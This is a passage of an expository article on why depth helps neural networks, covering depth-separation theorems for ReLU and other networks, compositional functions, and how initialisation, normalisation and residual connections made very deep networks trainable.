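The first term, x, is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It lies above the curve x², with the largest gap, 1/4, at the midpoint. Subtracting a triangle of height 1/4 leaves two straight pieces that meet the curve at 0, 1/2 and 1. Each piece is still too high by 1/16 at its own midpoint, and g₂(x)/16 has a tooth of that height over each piece. One sawtooth can correct all the pieces at once because x² curves equally everywhere, so the gap between the curve and a straight piece depends only on the piece's length.

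At x = 0.6 the sawtooths take the values 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, and the successive approximations are 0.4, 0.375, 0.3625 and 0.3609, approaching the correct value of 0.36. After m corrections the error is at most 1/4^(m+1), so nine corrections bring it below one in a million. Those nine corrections produce 512 pieces, about as many as the 500 that a single layer builds one at a time for the same accuracy. Each fold takes two units, and each layer after the first needs one more to carry the running total, so the nine hidden layers have 26 units altogether.

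Two hidden layers already bring much of this saving. The first can fold the interval into 20 parts, and the second can draw 25 pieces in each. That makes 500 pieces from 46 units, including one that carries a coarse outline of the curve. The same calculation for a much smaller error shows where further layers begin to matter:

| Largest error | One hidden layer, at least | Two hidden layers, enough | Repeated folding, enough |
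|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 353 units | 46 units | 26 units in 9 layers |
| 10⁻¹² | 353,553 units | 1,416 units | 56 units in 19 layers |

Yarotsky proved that this pattern is general. For any nonlinear function with two continuous derivatives, a ReLU network with a fixed number H of hidden layers needs at least a constant times ε^(−1/(2H)) units to approximate it with error ε. Each extra layer slows the growth, but it remains a power of 1/ε. The growth can be logarithmic only if the depth increases with the accuracy.

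Repeated folding also avoids the enormous weights of the two-unit sigmoid formula for x², since it needs no weight above 4. A rounding error doubles with each later fold, but its total effect stays small because the weights on the sawtooths shrink by a factor of four each time.

### From squares to smooth functions

A network that can square can also multiply, because

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

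Three squaring networks side by side can multiply two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 to within one millionth, by combining the squares of x, y and (x + y)/2. The sum is halved to keep it between 0 and 1. Together the networks use 87 units in ten hidden layers. Repeated multiplication by x gives higher powers of x, and a weighted sum of these powers is a polynomial. The errors add up with each multiplication, but adding one more fold to each squaring network cuts them by a factor of four.

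Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, reached similar results at about the same time by another route. Their networks contain threshold units as well as ReLUs. The threshold units extract the binary digits of x, one per layer. If b is such a digit and y lies between 0 and 1, a single ReLU multiplies them exactly:

b·y = ReLU(y + 2(b − 1))

This gives y when b is 1. When b is 0, the total is negative, so the output is 0. To square x, the network multiplies each digit by x, scales each product by the digit's place value and adds up the results. Reducing the error to one in a million takes 21 digits by their bound but only nine folds, because each digit halves the error while each fold quarters it.

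Networks that approximate polynomials can also approximate other smooth functions. Liang and Srikant considered functions on [0, 1] whose n-th derivative never exceeds n! in size, for every n up to about log₂(1/ε) + 2. The function sin x qualifies, but sin 10x does not, because its slope reaches 10. A polynomial of degree about log₂(1/ε) approximates any such function to within ε, and the resulting network has on the order of log(1/ε) layers and (log(1/ε))² ReLUs. They also proved that strongly convex functions, such as x², need on the order of log(1/ε) units at any depth, so neither construction can be improved by more than a constant factor for x².

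The condition on the derivatives is demanding, and it gets stricter as ε shrinks. Yarotsky instead assumes a fixed number n of derivatives, none larger than 1, and allows d inputs. The construction covers the cube with a grid. Near each grid point it uses a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's value and derivatives there. It multiplies each polynomial by a bump that fades to zero before the neighbouring grid points, and adds up the results. All of these steps are multiplications and sums, so a ReLU network can carry them out with a depth of order log(1/ε) and a number of units of order

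ε^(−d/n) · log(1/ε)

The factor ε^(−d/n) is the curse of dimensionality again, with the same exponent as in the classical theory. Folding lets the network approximate each polynomial with few units, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Yarotsky also notes that networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function already achieve this exponent. So for general smooth functions, part of depth's role is to make up for ReLU being piecewise linear.

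The proven advantage over shallower ReLU networks is also limited. Comparing the two bounds, Yarotsky finds that unlimited depth certainly beats H hidden layers if the number of derivatives, n, is greater than both 2 and 2dH, where d is the number of inputs. For ten inputs and two hidden layers, that means more than 40 derivatives. Below that threshold, depth may still help, but these bounds do not prove it.

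Later constructions gain more from depth. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for functions of d inputs with limited slope, in which a network of width W and depth L reaches an error of about (WL)^(−2/d). At fixed width, the number of units needed for an error of ε then grows as ε^(−d/2) instead of ε^(−d). For ten inputs and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10¹⁰ units instead of 10²⁰. By the counting argument, however, the weights must still hold about 10¹⁷ bits, so each of the 10¹⁰ weights needs millions of binary digits.

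Structure in the target function saves far more units. A general cubic polynomial in 784 inputs, the number of pixels in the small digit images, has about 80 million terms of degree three. Ignoring constants, Liang and Srikant's bound for approximating it with an error of one in a million is over 20 billion units, while their bound for a product of three weighted sums of the same inputs is about 73,000. The product can have just as many terms when expanded, but a network can compute the three sums first and then multiply them.

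## Which functions need depth, and do they resemble real tasks?

Telgarsky's sawtooth theorem compares networks of very different depths on a function of one input. For functions of many inputs, a single extra layer can save as many units. Some need exponentially many units at depth two (one hidden layer) but only polynomially many at depth three. The functions in the first proofs of this kind oscillate far faster than anything in ordinary data, so the case for depth in practice rests more on functions built from small parts.

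### Depth two against depth three

Each hidden unit of a depth-two network depends on the input through a single weighted sum, so its output changes along only one direction. A radial function depends only on the distance ‖x‖ from the origin, so it varies the same way in every direction. Depth three suits radial functions well because the first hidden layer can approximate the squares x₁², …, x_d², which add up to ‖x‖², and the second can compute a function of that sum.

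Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a depth-two network can need exponentially more width than a depth-three network to approximate the same function. For every large enough number of inputs d, they construct a nearly radial function with values between −2 and 2, and a probability distribution over the inputs. A depth-three network of width proportional to d^(19/4) computes the function, while every depth-two network of width up to c·e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units, with weights of any size.

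Their proof is based on frequencies. Each unit computes a function that varies in only one direction, so its frequencies lie on a line, which the input distribution thickens into a tube. The frequencies of a radial function spread evenly over spheres, and far from the origin each tube covers only about e^(−d) of a sphere. Since each unit supplies only one tube, covering a fixed share of the sphere takes exponentially many units.

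Eldan and Shamir tailored the input distribution to this argument. Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, used a simpler one, drawing two points x and x′ uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where ⟨x, x′⟩ = x₁x′₁ + … + x_d x′_d. If no weight exceeds 2ᵈ, the number of units a depth-two network needs grows as 2^(c·d·log d), where c is a positive constant. A depth-three network can reach any error ε with width 16πd⁵/ε. This target is also a function of a distance, because ‖x + x′‖² = 2 + 2⟨x, x′⟩ for points on the unit sphere.

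### A sine wave of the squared distance

Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, proved a separation for the most familiar distribution of all, in which the d inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Their target is

F(x) = sin(4π√d‖x‖²)

They require every weight and bias to stay below a constant times d + log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted root-mean-square error. For every small enough ε and every large enough even d, the widths are, up to constant factors,

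depth two: at least 2^(d/4) / (d + log(1/ε))²

depth three: at most d^(5/2)·(d + log(1/ε)) / ε

With ε fixed and constants ignored, the two expressions cross at about 160 inputs. At 784 inputs, they are about 10⁵³ and 10¹⁰.

The lower bound rests on rotations. Rotating the input leaves F unchanged, so F has the same correlation with a one-directional function g as with the average of all rotated copies of g. If g oscillates quickly, the rotated copies almost cancel. To measure this, Bortolotto and colleagues split each function into uncorrelated polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Averaging over rotations removes the parts of odd degree entirely. For even n, it preserves this fraction of the mean square of the degree-n part:

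K_n = 1·3·5·…·(n − 1) / [d(d + 2)(d + 4)·…·(d + n − 2)]

This fraction is the average n-th power of one coordinate of a random unit vector in d dimensions. It equals 1/d at degree 2 and 2^(1−d) at degree d, so in 100 dimensions it drops from 1/100 at degree 2 to about 10⁻³⁰ at degree 100.

Now let A be the root-mean-square size of everything in F of degree d or higher, and add up r one-directional functions, each of size at most M. Then

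mean squared error ≥ A² − 2A·√K_d·rM

Reducing the error to A²/2 therefore takes at least A/(4M√K_d) functions. Bortolotto and colleagues use the simpler estimate K_d ≤ 2^(−d/2), which gives the factor 2^(d/4) in their bound.

A is not small because F oscillates quickly. Over the typical range of ‖x‖², F has about 8d half-waves, while a radial polynomial of degree below d has fewer than d/2 zeros as a function of ‖x‖². The polynomial therefore has the wrong sign on many half-waves, much like a function with too few pieces to match a sawtooth. The limit on the weights keeps M small. With exponentially large weights, a few units could make up for their tiny correlations with F, and the argument would no longer rule them out.

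Every theorem and lemma in the paper has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol helped write the Lean version.

### The oscillation objection

When F has 784 input variables, enlarging a typical input by one part in 88,000 takes F through a full cycle of the sine. Few practical tasks have answers that are this sensitive to small changes in the input.

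Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, objected that the earlier separations, including one that two of them had proved, left it unclear whether the difficulty came from the number of inputs or from how rapidly the functions oscillated. The function in that earlier proof changes value across roughly d² thin shells, and Daniely's is equivalent to sin(2πd³‖x‖²). Dividing such a function by its steepest slope makes it vary slowly, but also shrinks the proven approximation error by the same factor.

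For radial functions, it comes from the oscillation. If a radial function's slope never exceeds 1 on the unit ball, Safran and colleagues proved that a depth-two network of width at most

(d/ε)^(C/ε⁹), for some constant C

approximates it with error below ε throughout the ball. A slowly varying radial function is close to a polynomial of low degree in ‖x‖², and one-directional functions can produce low-degree parts cheaply because averaging over rotations leaves much more of them. For any fixed ε the width is polynomial in d. At ε = 0.1, however, the exponent is C times a billion, so the theorem rules out exponential growth in d without offering a network of usable size.

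The same paper proves that the width cannot be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Even the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) needs exponential width under a suitable input distribution when the error must shrink in proportion to 1/d⁶. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for another simple function, which is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. It observes that every shell in Eldan and Shamir's function is the difference of two balls. If narrow depth-two networks could approximate balls accurately enough, about d² of them side by side could approximate the whole function, which is impossible. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) recounts experiments in which depth-three networks learned such balls better than depth-two networks with many more weights.

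Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, then found a target that answers the objection. Its slope and the radius of its domain stay constant as the number of input variables grows, yet a depth-two network cannot get its error below 0.05 without exponential width or exponential weights. A depth-three network can approximate it with polynomial width. The target extends a function of 0s and 1s, the parity of x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, to the unit ball. Most inputs lie close to one of exponentially many separate points, which may not be true of real data. The paper also cites a theorem by Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread uniformly over a cube, a depth-two network of polynomial width can approximate any function of limited slope to any fixed accuracy. Whether a third layer is necessary therefore depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the target.

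### Why larger fixed depths are hard to separate

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explained why no one had shown that some functions need depth five instead of four, or six instead of five. They compared ReLU networks with threshold circuits, which are networks of threshold units whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Suppose a function needs more than polynomial width at depth k, where k is at least 4, but only polynomial width at some larger fixed depth. Then, under mild conditions on that function and its inputs, some function also separates threshold circuits of depth k − 2 from deeper ones.

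For k = 4, that would solve an old problem about depth-two circuits with unlimited weights, and for k = 5, an equally old one about depth-three circuits. A further obstacle arises from k = 6 on. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that, if pseudorandom functions exist, most known methods for proving such lower bounds must fail against circuits that can compute them. Threshold circuits of depth four can compute the leading candidates for these functions.

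A construction that removes large weights links the two problems. Vardi and Shamir turn any polynomial-width network of depth k into one of depth 3k + 3 with small weights, in which most of the layers form a threshold circuit. Replacing that circuit with a shallower one would give a shallower network, so a proof that the network must be deep also proves that no shallower circuit can do the same computation. Vardi and Shamir also proved that fixed depths greater than three have no advantage over depth three for radial functions or functions of one input coordinate. Almost all earlier depth separations had used these two types of function.

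In August 2026, *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) got around the barrier by proving that, for every fixed k ≥ 2, some function separates depth k + 1 from depth k. A network of depth k + 1 can compute this function with width of order d⁴, while every depth-k network of width up to 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24.

The proof builds hard functions from easier ones. It places 2ᵈ tiny copies of a function that is hard at depth k − 1 in separate cubes, positioned so that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. Each first-layer ReLU unit bends along one hyperplane, so a first layer of w units bends on at most wd of the copies. On the others, the first layer is linear and merges with the second, which leaves the network too few layers to compute them. A deeper network avoids this problem by using its first hidden layer to fold the input space in many dimensions,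 mapping all the cubes onto one another.

Keeping the cubes this well separated requires an extreme scale. If the target's slope is at most 1, the inputs lie about 2 to the power of (k − 1)d³ from the origin, ignoring constants. For ten inputs and k = 3, that distance has about 600 digits. Shrinking the inputs to an ordinary range makes the slope exponentially large instead. Vardi and Shamir's conditions exclude such inputs, so the theorem settles nothing about circuits. It proves that every layer can matter, but the oscillation objection still fully applies. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a different kind of separation, which concerns learning.

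### Functions built from small parts

A compositional function feeds the outputs of simple functions of few variables into further such functions. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, study the case where the parts form a binary tree, for example

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

A network with one hidden layer and a smooth, non-polynomial activation function needs about ε^(−n/m) units to approximate general functions of n inputs, with m derivatives of limited size, to within an error of ε. This exponential growth with n is an example of the curse of dimensionality.

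A deep network with the same tree structure can approximate each part separately. Each part has only two inputs, so it takes about ε^(−2/m) units. Each part also merges two numbers into one, so reducing n inputs to a single output takes n − 1 parts, for a total of

(n − 1)·ε^(−2/m)

The errors of the parts must not grow out of control on the way up. If the network replaces h by P and the inputs a and b by approximations a′ and b′, then

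|h(a, b) − P(a′, b′)| ≤ |h(a, b) − h(a′, b′)| + |h(a′, b′) − P(a′, b′)|

The first term on the right is the error inherited from below, which is bounded because h has a limited slope. The second is the new error, which is at most ε.

*Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) states both counts as theorems. For n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 0.1⁻⁴ = 10,000 units and the deep one needs 7 × 0.1⁻¹ = 70. At ε = 0.01, they need 100 million and 700. Under the theorem's limit on the derivatives, each of the tree's three levels adds at most ε to the total error. Guaranteeing a total error of 0.1 therefore means approximating each part to within 0.033, which raises the deep network's count from 70 to 210, still far below 10,000.

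The count for deep networks holds for every function with this tree, but the count for shallow networks is a worst case over all smooth functions of eight inputs. A shallow network might do much better on the compositional ones. Mhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case could be a pathological function, and Poggio and colleagues say it is natural to assume an exponential lower bound for compositional functions. The guarantee for deep networks also requires that the network's connections contain the function's tree, so it doesn't apply if the first layer pairs x₁ with x₅ instead of x₂. Poggio and colleagues therefore attribute convolutional networks' advantage to the small patch of input each unit receives, and consider weight sharing across positions inessential.

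### Products and maxima

Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, supplied the missing lower bound for one simple compositional function, the product x₁x₂…x_n. With a smooth activation function σ, four units multiply two small numbers:

xy ≈ [σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(y − x)] / (4σ″(0))

The same idea works for n numbers with one unit for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs. Rolnick and Tegmark proved that a single hidden layer cannot use fewer than 2ⁿ units if the error has to be arbitrarily small. A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, with at most 4n units in all. For 64 inputs, their construction gives these totals:

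| Hidden layers | Numbers multiplied at once in each layer | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 8, then 8 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 4, then 4, then 4 | 336 |
| 6 | 2 in every layer | 252 |

Adding a second hidden layer gives almost all of the saving. Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no network with the same number of layers can do much better.

Their theorem covers activation functions with a suitable Taylor series, which excludes ReLU. It also requires arbitrarily high accuracy over a whole box of inputs. If every input is 1 or −1, the product depends only on whether an even or odd number of them are negative. Eldan and Shamir point out that a depth-two network can compute this parity function with a number of units proportional to n.

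The maximum of n numbers is another compositional function, and it needs less depth than its tree suggests. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), a knockout tournament finds the maximum exactly in ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no ReLU network could do it in fewer. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved this with a construction that takes

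⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers, for n ≥ 4

This is two layers instead of three for five numbers, and eight instead of ten for a thousand. For five numbers, the network adds five terms, subtracts four others and halves the result. Each term is a maximum of sums of two inputs that two hidden layers can compute, such as

max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄))

On the inputs 3, 1, 2, 0 and 1, the added terms are 6, 4, 5, 4 and 4, which total 23, and the subtracted terms are 5, 4, 4 and 4, which total 17. Half the difference is 3, the maximum. The subtraction, which a tournament lacks, cancels everything except twice the largest input.

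Rueß and colleagues have since shown that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of up to twelve numbers, according to *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026). The result matters for other functions too, because every function that a ReLU network can compute can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of weighted sums. Nobody has proved that any such function needs more than two hidden layers if the width is unlimited. But Safran constructed functions of moderate slope on a cube that three hidden layers can compute with polynomial width, while two hidden layers need at least 2^(d−1)/d units in the first layer. That bound is for exact computation, and approximation can be much easier. For approximating the maximum itself, *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023) proves only a polynomial gap between depths two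 and three.

### Are images and language compositional?

Mhaskar and colleagues argue that real tasks, such as recognising objects, are compositional. An algorithm for recognising objects should work wherever the object appears and whatever the size of the image, which they say requires repeating the same small operations at every position and scale. They make a similar argument for text, and also point to the visual cortex, where cells in successive areas respond to larger and larger parts of the scene. These arguments give good reason to expect a compositional algorithm to work, and the success of convolutional networks is consistent with them. But they do not show that every good algorithm for images must be compositional, and Mhaskar and colleagues expect no advantage from deep convolutional networks on the many functions that are not.

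The theorem also requires the parts of the hierarchy to be smooth and have few inputs, because the number of inputs to a part now appears in the exponent. A part that reads one number from each position of a 3 × 3 patch takes about 30,000 units at m = 2 and ε = 0.1. Layers in image networks often read 64 or more numbers at each position. With 64, a 3 × 3 patch has 576 inputs, and the same formula gives 10²⁸⁸ units. If compositional structure explains why these networks succeed, their parts must be much simpler than the theorem assumes.

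For language, the hierarchy is easier to document. Grammars divide sentences into phrases and phrases into smaller phrases or words. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers that predict which words can come next in languages with such a grammar. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar. The number of units grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of grammar rules, whereas memorising every sentence would take exponentially many units.

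Training can produce something similar. Nandakumar and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which transformers learned artificial grammars from example sentences alone. A linear classifier could read the hidden phrase labels from the networks' internal values. This is better evidence than an existence proof, though the languages were artificial.

Neither result shows that a shallower transformer would fail, since the construction gives only a sufficient number of layers. The grammars also have a fixed number of levels, which Nandakumar and colleagues justify by noting that limits on human memory make deep nesting rare in ordinary sentences. By the same reasoning, grammar alone would justify only a modest number of layers.

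## Why were networks with many layers hard to train, and what fixed it?

A deep network can need exponentially fewer units than a shallow one, but this helps only if gradient descent finds suitable weights. For decades it often failed in networks with more than a few layers, because the derivatives for the early layers were far too small or far too large. ReLU, better initial weights and normalisation largely solved that problem and made networks with tens of layers trainable. Residual connections then raised the limit to hundreds.

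### One factor per layer

Consider a network with a single unit in each of its L layers, so that layer k computes h_k = σ(z_k), where z_k = w_k h_{k−1} + b_k. By the chain rule,

∂h_L/∂h₀ = w₁σ′(z₁) · w₂σ′(z₂) · … · w_Lσ′(z_L)

The derivative for the first layer's weight contains nearly the same product. This product shrinks exponentially with depth if most factors are below 1 in size (vanishing gradients) and grows exponentially if most are above 1 (exploding gradients). Sepp Hochreiter described the problem in a 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed it in 1994 for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every step of a sequence.

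The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the product of slopes and weights across 20 layers with weights of 1 is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about 10⁻¹². If the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step changes the first weight by less than 10⁻¹³. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so this change is lost to rounding.

Enlarging the tiny derivatives would not fix this network, because the same product also limits how much the input can change the output. Moving the input from 0 to 1 changes the output by less than 10⁻¹², so with zero biases the network outputs about 0.659 whatever its input.

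Larger weights do not reliably fix this either. A weight of 4 gives a factor of 1 if the unit's total is near zero, but only 0.42 if the total is 2. A weight of 8 gives a factor of 2 near zero, which multiplies the derivative by about a million over 20 layers. In wider networks the factors are matrices, and their product can explode in some directions and vanish in others.

### Keeping the factors near one

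An active ReLU unit has a slope of exactly 1, so the derivative through active units is just a product of weights. An inactive unit has a slope of 0 and blocks the derivative, so a unit that is inactive on every training example stops learning.

The size of the remaining factors depends on the initial weights. Suppose each unit has n inputs, and the weights are random with mean zero and variance v. The mean square of a unit's total is nv times the mean square of its inputs. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, which halves the mean square, so each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by nv/2. Setting v = 2/n makes this factor 1. The same calculation applies to derivatives on the backward pass, with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs.

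For 20 layers of 512 ReLU units, the choice of v has these effects:

| Standard deviation of the initial weights | Factor per layer | Typical signal after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.044 (v = 1/n) | 0.71 | 0.001 |
| 0.0625 (v = 2/n) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 12,000 |

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2010 that a layer's initial weights have variance 2/(inputs + outputs), which equals 1/n when the layer has n inputs and n outputs. This suits activation functions with a slope of about 1 near zero. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun derived a variance of 2/n for ReLU in 2015.

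Initial weights set the factors only at the start of training, but normalisation controls the scale throughout. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, takes each unit's total, subtracts its mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Two learned constants then rescale and shift the result. If every weight into a layer doubles, the totals and their standard deviations double too, so the layer's output and its derivative with respect to its input stay the same. The overall size of the weights therefore does not affect the product. Transformers normalise across the numbers that represent a single token, so the result does not depend on other examples in the batch.

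### Why a deeper network fitted its training data worse

Even with these remedies, adding layers could make a network worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. All had batch normalisation and initial weights scaled for ReLU. The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer one on both the 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images. A plain network of 110 layers had an error rate above 60 per cent.

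Overfitting cannot explain this result. An overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but the 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer network on both. Approximation cannot be the obstacle either, because a 56-layer network can match the 20-layer network's training error. One could copy the trained 20-layer network and set the 36 extra layers to pass their input through unchanged, which ReLU permits because the values it receives from an earlier ReLU are never negative. Gradient descent failed to find this solution or any other as good.

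Kaiming He and colleagues also doubted that vanishing gradients caused the problem. Batch normalisation kept the forward signal from shrinking to zero, and they checked that the gradients were a reasonable size. The problem also persisted when they trained a plain network for three times as many steps on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not explain why.

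### Adding the input back

Their solution was the residual connection. If x is the input to a block of two or three layers, the block outputs

y = x + F(x)

where F is the function those layers compute. To pass x through unchanged, the block only needs to bring F to zero, which is easier than fitting the identity with several nonlinear layers. The addition needs no extra parameters. With it, the error on the CIFAR-10 test images fell from 8.75 per cent at 20 layers to 6.97 at 56 and 6.43 at 110.

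The gradient changes too. Writing x_l for the input to block l and adding up the blocks gives

x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

For a loss E, the chain rule then gives

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F_l(x_l) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})])

The 1, which is an identity matrix when x is a vector, passes the derivative from the end of the network to block l without multiplying it by any weights. Each factor F′ in the earlier product becomes 1 + F′. If the 20 sigmoid units with weights of 1 become residual blocks, each F′ is between 0 and 1/4, so the product is between 1 and 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Without the residual connections, the product was below 10⁻¹².

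The sum in brackets could equal −1 and cancel the identity term, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, consider this unlikely to happen for every example in a batch at once. They also tested how much the identity matters in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks. If each shortcut multiplies x by λ, the identity term becomes λ⁵⁴, which for λ = 0.5 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

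| What the shortcut carries | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|
| x | 6.61% |
| 0.5x | above 20% |
| 0.5x, with F(x) halved too | 12.35% |
| x times a learned gate that starts near 0.5 | 12.86% |
| x times a learned gate that starts near 0.998 | 6.91% |
| x after a learned 1 × 1 convolution | 12.22% |

A gate of 0.998 still leaves a factor of nearly 0.9 after 54 blocks, which fits its good result. The gates and convolutions add parameters and can reproduce the plain shortcut exactly or very nearly, so these networks can represent whatever the standard one can. Their training error was still higher, which again suggests that the problem was optimisation.

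In the 2015 design, a ReLU after each addition still altered the signal passing along the shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues moved the ReLU and the normalisation into the F branch, which lowered the error of a 164-layer network from 5.93 to 5.46 per cent. A 1,001-layer network with the new design had an error of 4.62 per cent.

A deeper network can also do worse because of ordinary overfitting. In the 2015 experiments, a residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1 per cent, but its test error was 7.93 per cent, higher than that of the 110-layer network. Overfitting is the likely explanation because the training error was so low.

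Residual connections did not fully solve the optimisation problem. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the 2015 residual design has a higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164. In simplified networks, *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found that going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.055 to 0.083 with residual connections and from 0.13 to 0.46 without them. The 44-layer network without residual connections had to be trained at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others, which may account for part of its larger increase in loss.

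### Why late transformer layers tend towards doing nothing

Transformers combine residual connections with normalisation, and the order matters. The original design normalised after each addition (post-norm):

x_{l+1} = Norm(x_l + F_l(x_l))

This puts a rescaling on the shortcut at every layer. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), gradients in such a network grow or decay exponentially with depth. Most large language models therefore normalise only the input to F (pre-norm):

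x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(Norm(x_l))

The shortcut is now unobstructed, but nothing limits the size of the running total x, known as the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of its growth. If the layers add independent vectors of length 1, the total after L layers is about √L long. The hundredth layer then changes the stream by only about a tenth of its length, unless it learns to produce a much larger output. The layer's derivative F′ shrinks in the same way, because normalisation divides by the length of x. The factor I + F′ therefore approaches I, and the layer does little more than pass its input through.

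Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that nearly half the layers in several popular model families contribute less than expected, which they attribute to this effect. Their proof, which *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates, assumes that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth. *Transformers Get Stable* instead derives linear growth, as in the simple model. Under linear growth, layers 51 to 100 double the stream's variance, just as layers 26 to 50 did, so the effect of each layer fades only gradually. Exponential growth would require layer outputs to grow in proportion to the stream, so they would not fade relative to it.

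Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, which slows the growth, and tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) found no improvement in the use of later layers on three measures. The simple model may explain why. If layer l's output shrinks to 1/√l, the stream's length after 100 layers is about 2.3 instead of 10, but the hundredth layer adds only 0.1, so its relative contribution falls from 10 per cent to about 4.

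Very deep transformers are still hard to train. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers at one shared learning rate. Training with post-norm diverged at 192 layers and above, and models with 1/√l scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. Models using the paper's own method kept improving over almost the whole range, though the 512-layer result comes from a single run. A separate search over learning rates at every depth also suggested that the differences came from the methods rather than the shared learning rate.

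### Learning rates that survive a change of depth

Because all layers change the same stream, the best learning rate usually depends on the number of layers. Finding it for a large model takes a lot of computing power, since trying several learning rates means training the model several times. Depth scaling rules are meant to let engineers choose the learning rate on a shallow model and reuse it on a deep one.

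Suppose each of L blocks multiplies its output by L^(−a) before adding it to the residual stream. At the start of training the outputs are nearly independent, so their sum is about √L · L^(−a) in size, and a = 1/2 keeps it constant as L grows. But a training step moves all the blocks in directions that lower the same loss, so their effects add up to about L · L^(−a) · η, where η is the size of each block's update.

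Depth-μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues published in 2023, uses a = 1/2. With Adam, an optimiser whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate η, η must then fall as 1/√L to keep the total effect of a step constant. CompleteP, which Nolan Dey and colleagues published in 2025, uses a = 1, so η can stay the same. When a network grows from 16 blocks to 64, depth-μP halves both the multiplier and the learning rate, while CompleteP divides the multiplier by four and leaves the learning rate unchanged.

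The argument for CompleteP is that under depth-μP, the weights in each block change less during training as depth grows. A block whose weights barely change behaves almost like a linear function of those weights, so it learns less than its nonlinear layers would allow. CompleteP sets a = 1, which makes the weights in every block change by a similar amount at any depth.

### Several residual streams

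Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, typically four. If the rows of a matrix X hold the streams, a layer computes

X_{l+1} = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X_l)

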